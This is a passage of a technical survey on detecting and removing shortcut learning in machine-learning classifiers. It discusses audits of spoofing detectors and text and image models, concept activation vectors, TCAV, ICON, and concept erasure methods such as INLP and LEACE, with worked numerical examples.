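Damage can also hide a shortcut if the auditor measures the gap by worst-group accuracy. Suppose suppressing the shortcut corrects ten errors per hundred in the worst group, while the damage adds ten new errors per hundred in every group. Worst-group accuracy stays the same, although the gap to the other groups narrows by ten points. For this reason, Brown and colleagues advise against measures that mostly follow overall performance, such as the worst group's performance.

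The test also requires retraining, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't run it. It provides less evidence about one finished model than a paired edit would, because it uses a family of related models to examine a way of training a model on particular data.

### When the attribute is medically relevant

It may seem wrong to call age a shortcut, because age affects the risk of many diseases and a doctor would take it into account. Under the usual definition, any reliance on a shortcut is a fault, which makes sense for the background in a bird photo but not for a patient's age.

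Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's effect on a model as shortcut learning only if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides what counts as a considerable improvement. Under this definition, age can be a legitimate input to a model and the model can still rely on it too much, for example by giving it more weight than visible signs of disease.

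This definition makes the verdict depend on the data used to measure performance. On test patients with the same artificial age link as in training, models trained with the stronger link had a higher AUC, 0.901 instead of 0.882. The advantage disappeared on patients without the link. An auditor therefore has to measure the benefit of using age on patients like those the model will serve.

### Separating a shortcut from unfamiliar recordings

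Editing is easier when the suspected cue occupies its own part of the input. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that distinguish genuine voice recordings from synthetic ones. These detectors often do well on standard tests and badly elsewhere. One possible cause is a shortcut, such as the length of the silence before the speech, which differs between the real and fake recordings in a common training set. The other is domain shift, meaning new recordings differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the label, such as compression by a telephone network.

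In Rubio and colleagues' framework, a detector has a shortcut dependency on a cue if two conditions hold. The cue must be associated with the label in the training data and must not be an inherent trace of speech synthesis. The detector's representation must also encode the cue beyond what those inherent traces explain. Rubio and colleagues checked the association by comparing the distributions of 11 acoustic properties in real and fake recordings. Properties of the silent parts separated real from fake most clearly. They tested the detectors by adding four seconds of silence or noise, removing ranges of frequencies or changing the volume.

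They measured the damage as the relative increase in detection cost, a weighted sum of both kinds of error:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{cost}_{\text{changed}} - \text{cost}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{cost}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table compares two detectors with the same architecture. One was trained on recordings with only artificial noise and distortion added, and the other with a broader set of changes, including trimming the silence. The costs after each change are approximate because they are calculated from the published δ values and the rounded clean costs.

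| Change to the test recordings | Noise training: cost (δ) | Trimmed silence: cost (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Silence before the speech, fakes only | 0.26 (+63.7) | 0.30 (+0.5) |
| Silence before the speech, all recordings | 0.26 (+63.1) | 0.18 (−0.1) |
| Silence after the speech, fakes only | 0.18 (+43.7) | 0.28 (+0.4) |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed, all recordings | 0.14 (+33.0) | 1.83 (+8.0) |

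Rubio and colleagues conclude that the noise-trained detector relied on silence and the detector trained on trimmed recordings did not. The results for padding all recordings support this, since the noise-trained detector's cost rose by about 0.25 and the other's fell slightly. But the relative figures exaggerate the contrast, because the noise-trained detector started from a cost close to zero. When only the fakes had extra silence before the speech, its cost rose by about 0.26 and the other's by 0.10, but the detector trained on trimmed recordings still had the higher cost.

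The same problem affects a comparison between datasets. Adding noise before the fake speech raised the noise-trained detector's detection cost by 66 times its clean value on the 2019 test set, but by only 0.67 times on the 2021 set. Rubio and colleagues attribute the smaller relative increase to the 2021 organisers removing initial silence from genuine recordings. However, the clean cost was already 0.302 on the 2021 set, so the absolute increase was about 0.20, not far below the 0.26 on the 2019 set.

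Silence before the speech might also harm detection by pushing speech out of the input, since the detectors take only about four seconds of audio. Silence after the speech can't do this, yet it still raised the noise-trained detector's cost about 45-fold.

To identify domain shift, Rubio and colleagues compared how much each change to the recordings harmed different detectors. Compression raised the cost metric by similar proportions for both detectors, 0.81 and 0.68, which they take as a sign of domain shift. Removing low frequencies also harmed both, which they attribute to losing genuine evidence of synthesis. However, similar damage doesn't rule out a shortcut, because both detectors might rely on the same one. The comparison is informative for silence because one detector was trained on recordings with the silence trimmed.

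### Finding shortcuts in text and confirming them

An auditor has to suspect silence or age before testing it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for possible shortcuts in text classifiers, then tests whether a model relies on them. In its main task, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The method works in four steps:

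1. **Propose.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. **Filter.** Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a separate part. For the sentence pairs, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten.
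3. **Screen.** For each pattern, the method takes examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.
4. **Edit.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.

Under this method, a pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the task and confirmed nine of the ten patterns as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table lists four of the patterns. An odds ratio of 10 means the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present.

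| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

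The pattern with the strongest association in the data was the only one that failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on the pattern, which is true, but this example supports it only weakly. The estimated effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation, which passed the test with 421 edited pairs. This pattern had only 27. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test with so few pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the result is inconclusive, as it was for acne.

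For the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's average change on the same edited sentences was below three points in every training run. Both models were trained on the same data, so examining the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried film reviews, where the filter selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This is probably because an edit has to preserve the sentiment, so other words continue to express it. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected the result for a different reason, that such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to recognise. But removing a core feature should also change the predictions of a classifier that relies on it. The result shows that BERT did not depend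 on those particular words, but it provides little evidence about whether they are shortcuts or core features.

When a text contains several patterns, the method normally removes them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of each. An edit can also change the text's correct label, and a correct change in the classifier's answer can then look like reliance. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

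A change in probability also doesn't show how much of an accuracy gap the pattern explains. Ravuru and Srivastava come closer to measuring this on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic comments. They used nine confirmed patterns to form groups and retrained BERT's final layer on balanced data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by people. The patterns are therefore useful substitutes for human labels. However, rebalancing can improve accuracy for other reasons, so the gain doesn't measure how many errors the shortcuts cause.

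### Comparing image regions

An auditor may know the attribute but not where it appears in an image. For instance, people usually can't tell which parts of a chest X-ray reveal a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation called OSCAR. It requires labels for the attribute, but nobody has to mark the shortcut in the images.

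OSCAR compares the audited model with a model trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. For each model, an attribution method estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the answer. OSCAR ranks the regions by contribution and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then computes a partial correlation, which measures how closely the rankings of the audited model and the attribute predictor agree after accounting for the balanced model's ranking.

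When the training data was strongly skewed, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 in tests on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, and they fell as the researchers made the data more balanced. A probe detected gender in the portrait models almost equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.98 for the most skewed data and 0.97 for the balanced data. OSCAR's correlation therefore followed the skew much more closely than the probe's AUC did.

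The correlation is indirect evidence. Two models may use the same region for different reasons, and comparing regions across images makes sense only if the images are roughly aligned. For a more direct test, the researchers reduced the influence of the suspected regions inside a portrait model and strengthened the regions linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but when the maps of these regions were shuffled, it averaged about 21%. On chest X-rays, the same intervention raised worst-group accuracy by only about four points for one network and slightly lowered it for another.

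OSCAR produces one map for a whole dataset, which can hide shortcuts that occur only in some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) made a map for each image and grouped images with similar patterns. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of that second half contained well over a fifth of its errors, so the groups can help an auditor decide which images to inspect first.

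Covering the suspected regions gave less consistent results. For one type of network, covering regions identified from the image groups narrowed the largest accuracy gap on chest X-rays by 5.9 percentage points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. On Waterbirds, covering the suspected regions widened the gap by 1.7 points. Achara and colleagues caution that their maps are not ground-truth evidence of what causes a model's answers.

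## What does a direction in a model's representation show about a shortcut?

Region maps such as OSCAR's show where in an image a shortcut may lie. Other methods look for the shortcut in a layer's representation, where each image is a point. Replacing an image's background moves its point. If this shift is about the same for every image, a single vector, called the background's concept direction, can describe it. An auditor who knows this direction can test whether a model relies on the background without having to edit every image.

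### Estimating the direction

Let a(x) be the representation of picture x, and let t be 1 for a water background and 0 for a land background. The usual method is to train a linear probe, which predicts t from a(x). With ridge regression, one of several ways to train it, the probe's weight vector h and constant b minimise

$$\sum_i \left(t_i - h^\top a(x_i) - b\right)^2 + \lambda\|h\|^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Logistic regression and support vector machines minimise other losses but also produce a weight vector. Researchers who use this vector as a concept direction call it a concept activation vector, or CAV.

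A simpler estimate is the difference between the mean representation of pictures with the concept and that of pictures without it:

$$v = \bar{a}_{t=1} - \bar{a}_{t=0}$$

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) show that the probe predicts the label from the activations, while the difference of means, v, does the reverse and gives the best linear prediction of the activations from the label t, a(x) ≈ tv + b. They also call v a concept activation vector (CAV).

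If the auditor can edit the concept, each pair of pictures gives its own direction:

$$v_i = a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})$$

The average of these vectors is also a difference of means, but with everything except the concept held fixed. It is the most direct estimate, although any fault in the editing also affects the direction.

### Why the estimates differ

A probe's weights describe how to combine activations to predict a concept, not how the concept changes those activations. Suppose a water background adds 1 to activation z₁ and leaves activation z₂ unchanged. The picture's brightness, which is unrelated to the background, adds the same random amount, with variance 0.5, to both activations. Each activation also has separate noise with variance 0.25.

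The concept direction is (1, 0), but the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.67). It subtracts part of z₂ because z₂ indicates how much of z₁ comes from brightness. With equal numbers of both backgrounds, this raises the probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%. The probe's weights are 34° away from the concept direction, and a reader who mistook them for that direction would wrongly conclude that adding water lowers z₂.

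Pahde and colleagues call a signal like brightness a distractor. They prove that the directions found by logistic regression and support vector machines tend to tilt away from the concept direction, because the tilt reduces the variation within each set of pictures. The difference of means does not tilt, since brightness averages out. Scale also affects the two estimates differently. If a layer is rescaled so that z₁ is 1,000 times as large, the concept's effect on z₁ and the difference of means in z₁ both become 1,000 times as large, but the weight on z₁ in an unpenalised logistic probe becomes 1,000 times smaller.

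Pahde and colleagues compared the estimates on pictures where they could add or remove the concept. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped parts of computer-drawn birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image network, the difference of means was closer to the paired directions than the probe's weights were. However, the probe was better at identifying which pictures contained the concept.

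The difference of means removes only distractors that are unrelated to the concept. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land, so the difference of means includes much of the difference between the birds. In the linear example, where the representation consists of the core and shortcut measurements, changing land to water moves the average by (0, 2), but the difference of means with the Waterbirds proportions is (1.67, 2). The table gives the angle between each estimate and the true direction, assuming unlimited data.

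| Distractor | Least-squares probe | Difference of means | Difference within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, unrelated to the background | 34° | 0° | 0° |
| Type of bird, correlated with the background | Under 5° | 40° | 0° |

The probe does well with the correlated birds because the shortcut measurement has so little noise that the bird adds almost no information about the background. If the measurement were noisier, the probe would give more weight to the bird.

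An auditor can correct the difference of means by computing it separately for waterbirds and landbirds and averaging the two results. This requires class labels and enough examples of each combination, including the rare ones. Correcting for one correlated feature does not correct for any others. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Reading a concept, relying on it and making errors

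An auditor can ask whether the background can be read from the representation, whether the output responds to the background, and whether that response causes errors. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance by dividing a network at one layer into an encoder, which produces the representation z, and a readout, which turns z into a score. Reliance on a concept, such as the background, then depends on how the readout responds when the concept changes z.

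For a linear readout with weights w, there is an exact condition. If changing the concept by an amount t moves the representation from z to z + tv, the score changes by

$$s(z + tv) - s(z) = t\, w^\top v$$

Any change in the concept's value t changes the score unless w·v = 0, meaning that the weights are perpendicular to the concept direction. In that case, the output does not depend on the concept. With two classes, w is the difference between their weight vectors. With more classes, the condition has to hold for the difference between every pair of class weight vectors.

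This independence concerns what happens when only the concept changes. A classifier that uses only the bird satisfies the condition, but most of its "waterbird" predictions on the Waterbirds training data are still for pictures with water, because most of the waterbirds appear in those pictures.

The condition also requires the right v. In the brightness example, a classifier with weights (0, 1) uses only z₂, so adding water has no effect on its score. If an auditor used the probe's weights as v, the product would be −0.67 and the classifier would appear to rely on water. The auditor would also miss the reliance on water of a classifier with weights (0.67, 1), because its product with the probe's weights is zero although water changes its score by 0.67. Using the difference of means as v causes a similar false alarm for the classifier that uses only the bird. With the Waterbirds proportions,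 w·v is 1.67 instead of zero.

The next table applies the three questions to classifiers that share one representation, using the noise levels of the original linear example.

| Weights (bird, background) | Background readable? | w·v, land to water | Minority error | Minority error, neutral background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| (1, 0.1) | Yes | 0.2 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
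| (1, 0.6) | Yes | 1.2 | 21.8% | 2.6% |

A probe predicts the background almost perfectly in each case, so its accuracy doesn't show which classifier uses the background. The product w·v distinguishes the classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many errors they make. The classifier with a background weight of 0.1 relies on the background but makes few extra errors, because the bird usually has more influence on the prediction.

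To work out which errors depend on the shortcut, the auditor needs each picture's score. For the classifier with weights (1, 0.6), a neutral background raises the score of a waterbird on land by 0.6, which is half of w·v. It therefore corrects errors with scores between −0.6 and 0 but not those with lower scores. This gives 192 shortcut-dependent errors per 1,000 minority birds, the same number found by editing the backgrounds.

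In a real network, changing the background may shift the representations of different pictures by different amounts. An average w·v of zero could then hide positive effects on some pictures and negative effects on others. For a linear readout, w·v_i is the change in score between the two pictures in pair i, so an auditor can check on a sample of edited pairs how well the average direction predicts individual changes.

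### Testing nonlinear readouts

If the readout has several layers, its response to the concept can differ from picture to picture. The gradient ∇s(z) takes the place of w, and the change in score is the sum of the responses along the path from z to z + v:

$$s(z + v) - s(z) = \int_0^1 \nabla s(z + tv)^\top v \; dt$$

The product ∇s(z)·v measures only how the score responds to a very small change at z. Suppose a readout lowers the "waterbird" score only when a land activation exceeds 0.5. For a bird on water with a land activation of 0, the gradient in the land direction is zero, but moving the bird to a forest could still raise the activation to 1 and lower the score by 0.5. An auditor can check for such effects by moving the representation the full distance along v and recomputing the score.

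The best-known test based on the gradient is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It takes the pictures X⁺ that contain the concept and computes the share for which a small step along the concept direction raises the class score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X^{+} : \nabla s(a(x))^\top v > 0\}\right|}{|X^{+}|}$$

A TCAV score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little consistent effect, while scores near 1 or 0 suggest a positive or negative effect. Pahde and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the direction, using the computer-drawn birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. With the difference of means as the direction, the scores for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. With probe weights they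 were closer to 0.5, which understated the networks' reliance. For ResNet-18 the choice of direction made no difference.

TCAV counts the signs of directional derivatives and ignores their sizes, so it doesn't measure how strongly a model relies on a concept. For example, a linear readout has the same gradient w for every picture, so the score for a concept direction v is 1 whether w·v is 0.001 or 10. If the true value of w·v is zero, a tiny error in estimating v is enough to give a score of 0 or 1. Repeating the test with directions estimated from random subsets of the data, as Pahde and colleagues did, can expose this instability.

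### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Probes and CAVs test one concept at a time, so a concept can score highly just because it is correlated with another. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents ICON, a method that analyses all the labelled concepts together with the correct class, called the outcome, and estimates what share of the variance in a layer's activations belongs to each.

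Let H be a table of activations with one row per picture, and C a table of the concept labels and the outcome for the same pictures. After putting every column on the same scale, ICON works as follows:

1. **Find a shared component.** Partial least squares, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted sum of activations, Hu, and the weighted sum of concepts, Cq, that have the largest covariance. The weight vectors u and q have length 1.
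2. **Repeat.** The method subtracts this component from both tables and looks for the next one. It stops when a new component explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
3. **Divide each component.** It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in q and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the higher-ranked ones have not already explained.

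The importance of concept k is its total credit over all components:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\,\Delta SS_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}, \qquad \sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

ΔSS is the extra variance that the concept explains in component i, γ_i describes how strongly each activation varies with that component, and σ² is the unexplained share. For example, suppose a single activation exactly follows a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone explains 36% of the activation's variance, but ICON ranks sex first and attributes 100% of the variance to it, leaving none for income.

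To check ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated small images from 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. They trained 90 networks and measured each concept's true importance by varying that concept in the program that generated the images. They then gave ICON and seven other methods 500 images and 30 of the concepts. An error of 0.22 means a method gave 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

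| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, though it still misplaced between a fifth and a third of the importance. At the output, ordinary regression with all the concepts did slightly better than ICON. When a concept with no effect on the images had a correlation of 0.6 with one that had an effect, its linear probe score was 8 to 12 times as high as without the correlation, while its ICON score was at most 1.2 times as high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs, since their scores were not meant to be shares of variance.

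The skin-cancer test is closer to a real audit. Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on photographs of skin lesions, none of which showed the edge of a microscope lens. They audited it on pictures with this artefact added to between 10% and 90% of the melanomas. In the last two layers, ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance every time, but the share the linear probe gave it rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. The network had learned to recognise melanoma, so a probe could probably predict the artefact from signs of melanoma.

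They repeated the test with a timestamp that never appeared in training but was correlated with the microscope in the audit data. ICON again stayed below 1%. The difference of means gave the timestamp about 9%, and TCAV with probe weights ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets.

Both tests assume that the artefact's true importance is zero because it was absent from the training data. Its absence rules out a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar artefact can still change a network's output. Comparing the scores of the same photographs with and without the artefact would have checked the assumption directly.

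ICON also detected a shortcut when the training data contained one. As the share of melanoma pictures with a microscope in the training data rose from zero to 90%, the microscope's importance at the output rose from almost nothing to 43%. At 90%, the network's accuracy was 7.0 percentage points higher on pictures with the artefacts than on clean ones. The 43% is a share of the importance given to the listed concepts and classes, so it does not directly measure the share of errors due to the shortcut.

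ICON measures what a network's layers encode. The microscope artefact took up a large share of the early layers even in the network that had never trained on it, because it was visible in the audit pictures. In later layers, its share faded in that network but persisted in one trained with the shortcut. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to the output and confirming any suspicion with a separate test.

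One network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON pointed to sex as the main concept at the output, while a probe also gave high scores to several health-related concepts. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%, so about two thirds of its advantage over chance had depended on the correlation between them.

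ICON's way of dividing shared variance can also hide a shortcut. Consider the final score of the linear shortcut model with weights (1, 0.6), audited with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds:

| Audit data | Share for the outcome | Share for the background | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% of pictures | 88% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Background unrelated to the bird | 62% | 22% | 16% |

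The model is the same in both rows and gets about 22% of minority birds wrong. When the audit data are correlated, the outcome ranks first and is credited with nearly all the variance it shares with the background. An auditor should therefore use data in which the suspected shortcut and the class are only weakly related, as Rane and colleagues did when they compared the microscope networks on audit data with a correlation of 0.30.

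ICON needs a label for every concept on its list, and it can't discover concepts that aren't on the list. It also assumes that activations vary linearly with the concepts. A large unexplained share may indicate a missing concept or a nonlinear encoding, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

### Searching for shortcuts without labels for them

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for unlabelled shortcuts. For each class, they cut patches from the pictures the network assigns to it. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to find concept vectors, usually ten, whose weighted sums approximate the patches' activations. Since no weight can be negative, a concept is either present to some degree or absent.

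The method then examines the network's errors. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. For each error, the method changes the representation a in the direction that lowers the loss L for the correct label y:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y)$$

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer and d is the step size. If the network relies on water, the step should add a water concept to false negatives, which lack it, and remove it from false positives. The bias score of concept k is the average of the two effects:

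$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\mathrm{FN}} + E_{\mathrm{FP}}\right)$$

E_FN is the net share of false negatives to which the step adds the concept, and E_FP is the net share of false positives from which it removes the concept. If these are 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut.

The gradient tests reliance in much the same way as w·v. When the rest of the network is linear and there are two classes, the gradient step always follows the difference between their weight vectors, so it adds concepts that push the readout toward the correct class. Restricting the test to errors also gives information about whether such a concept was missing or misleading in those cases.

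On Waterbirds, the patches that most strongly activated the high-scoring concepts showed mainly background, such as bamboo for landbirds and waves for waterbirds. The concepts the method selected had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background label, compared with 0.15 for the others. Suppressing the selected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%.

The results for CelebA are harder to interpret. The selected concepts had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the others, and one showed mainly long blond hair. That concept might represent the length of the hair, a possible shortcut, or its colour, the core feature. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over too many parts of the face for patches of a single size to capture. Suppressing the concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. On Colored MNIST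 the method found the colours, but suppressing them didn't improve worst-group accuracy, perhaps because doing so also removed information about the digits.

The method needs the network's activations and gradients, a separate set of pictures with class labels, and enough errors to compare. The shortcut also has to appear in those pictures. If the pictures have the same skewed proportions as the training data, the most useful errors are rare.

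The method also assumes that errors come from missing or misleading shortcuts rather than from core features that are hard to see. Suppose a network ignores the background, but some waterbirds are too blurred to activate its waterbird concept, and some landbirds look enough like waterbirds to activate it. The step would add the concept to the blurred waterbirds and remove it from those landbirds, so the core feature would get a high bias score.

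The method raised an average of one or two false alarms per network on a version of Colored MNIST without the correlation between colour and digit. The selected concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and none scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them. An auditor still has to inspect the patches and test whether a selected concept is a shortcut.

*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 paper, compares networks rather than errors. It first uses automatic concept discovery to find visual patterns in a network trained on data with a shortcut, then follows those patterns through the layers. The patterns predicted the label on data with the shortcut correlation but stopped predicting it when the correlation changed.

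In a network trained without the shortcut correlation, the same patterns, defined by example images, were still separable and formed coherent regions. They also predicted the label again when the test data included the correlation. Neither result shows that a network relies on the patterns. Interventions gave more direct evidence, since weakening the patterns changed what the network relied on for its predictions.

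The comparison requires a second network trained without the shortcut correlation, which is often unavailable for the same reason a clean classifier is hard to obtain. The patterns also became harder to trace in the final stage, where the network pools information from different positions before classifying the image. The method follows localised patterns, so it may be less suited to shortcuts with no particular location, such as overall brightness.

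### Following a cue through the layers

A cue can also spread to other positions before the final stage. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this with pairs of pictures that differ in one cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's original position with those from the picture without the cue, then let the network finish its computation. Their withdrawability score compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of removing the cue from the picture:

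$$W_l = \frac{s(x) - s_l^{\text{replaced}}}{s(x) - s(x^{\text{without cue}})}$$

Suppose the score for the predicted class is 5 with the cue and 2 without it. If the replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 0.9, so it removes most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 4.7, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two representations remained at the cue's original position. This share began to fall while W was still high, and W fell in later layers. The cue's influence first spread to other positions and then became impossible to remove at the original position.

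If a replacement in a late layer has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network ignores a cue. The same mechanism could explain why patching the parts of a late layer that correspond to the objects had no effect in the object-counting study described earlier. An auditor can check by replacing all of the layer's activations, which has the same effect as changing the picture if the input reaches the rest of the network only through that layer.

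The method requires a mask of the cue and a matching picture without the cue. Wang and Lu included only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score by a set amount, so their results show how a known reliance develops across layers, not how to detect an unknown one.

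## What happens when the shortcut's direction is removed?

Developers can also use an estimate of the shortcut's direction to change the model. Concept erasure alters the representation so that a given kind of classifier can no longer detect the shortcut in it. Other methods leave the shortcut detectable but reduce its influence on the output.

### Projecting out one direction

The simplest form of erasure subtracts from each representation z its component along the concept direction v:

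$$z' = z - \frac{v^\top z}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For a linear readout with weights w, this is the same as leaving the representation alone and changing the weights:

$$w' = w - \frac{w^\top v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The new weights are perpendicular to v, as independence from the concept requires, but the result depends heavily on the choice of v. The table shows the results of applying the projection to the shortcut model from the linear example, with v estimated in two of the ways described in the previous section, as the difference within each class and as the plain difference of means with the Waterbirds proportions.

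| Direction removed | Remaining weights (bird, background) | Error, matching background | Error, conflicting background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.6) | 0.1% | 21.8% |
| Within each class: (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Difference of means: (1.67, 2) | (0.29, −0.25) | 38% | under 0.1% |

Removing the right direction leaves only the errors on birds that are hard to classify. Removing the difference of means instead, which also reflects the type of bird, leaves a classifier that treats water as evidence against a waterbird. Its worst-group accuracy is 62%, down from 78%, and the worst groups are now those in which the background matches the bird.

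Even if the shortcut's direction is estimated exactly, it can overlap with useful features, so removing it also removes part of them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that when two features' directions have cosine ρ, projecting out one direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's squared length, or 66% at ρ = 0.58. An oblique projection can remove one feature and keep the other intact, but it has to stretch some representations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor rises from 1.2 at ρ = 0.58 to 3.2 at ρ = 0.95, so noise grows as the two directions get closer.

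### Repeating the projection with new probes

A network may encode a concept along several directions, and a new probe can then still find it after one projection. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project the representations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
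3. Train a new probe on the result and project again, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest value.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They selected 7,500 words with a strong male association, 7,500 with a strong female association and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the male words from the female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information that a linear classifier could not use.

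Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference of means, which was enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender. INLP's later rounds reduced some measures of bias further, but random projections had a similar effect. Removing enough directions eventually damages most of what a representation contains, so a fall in measured bias isn't always due to removing the concept.

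### Equalising the means

*LEACE* (2023) shows that a concept is linearly erased, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess under any convex loss such as logistic loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each representation with the average for its concept value never increases a linear classifier's average loss. If those averages are equal, the classifier then gets the same input for every example and can only make a constant guess.

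The method in the paper, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W (z - \mu)$$

Here μ is the overall mean. The formula works in three steps:

1. **Whiten.** The matrix W rescales the centred representations so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. **Project.** P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept. For a concept with two values, this is a single direction.
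3. **Unwhiten and subtract.** W⁺ returns that part to the original scale, and the method subtracts it from z.

LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any method that erases a concept by a linear map plus a constant. It needs no repeated training, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit it.

Equal means also come at a cost when the concept is correlated with the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure must then either destroy the linear evidence for the task or leave the concept readable within a class. Suppose a score has the same average for waterbirds on land and on water, m₁, and the same average for landbirds on both, m₀. If π is the share of waterbirds among the pictures with a given background, the gap between the average scores on the two backgrounds is

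$$(\pi_{\text{water}} - \pi_{\text{land}})(m_1 - m_0)$$

In the Waterbirds training set, the shares are 85% and 1.6%, so the gap can be zero only if m₁ equals m₀. If they are equal, the score no longer separates waterbirds from landbirds on average.

In the two-feature model, the background is still easy to identify among waterbirds after LEACE equalizes the means. Apart from a constant, LEACE leaves a multiple of the score in the third row of the table above. That score ranks a random waterbird on land above a random waterbird on water 99% of the time.

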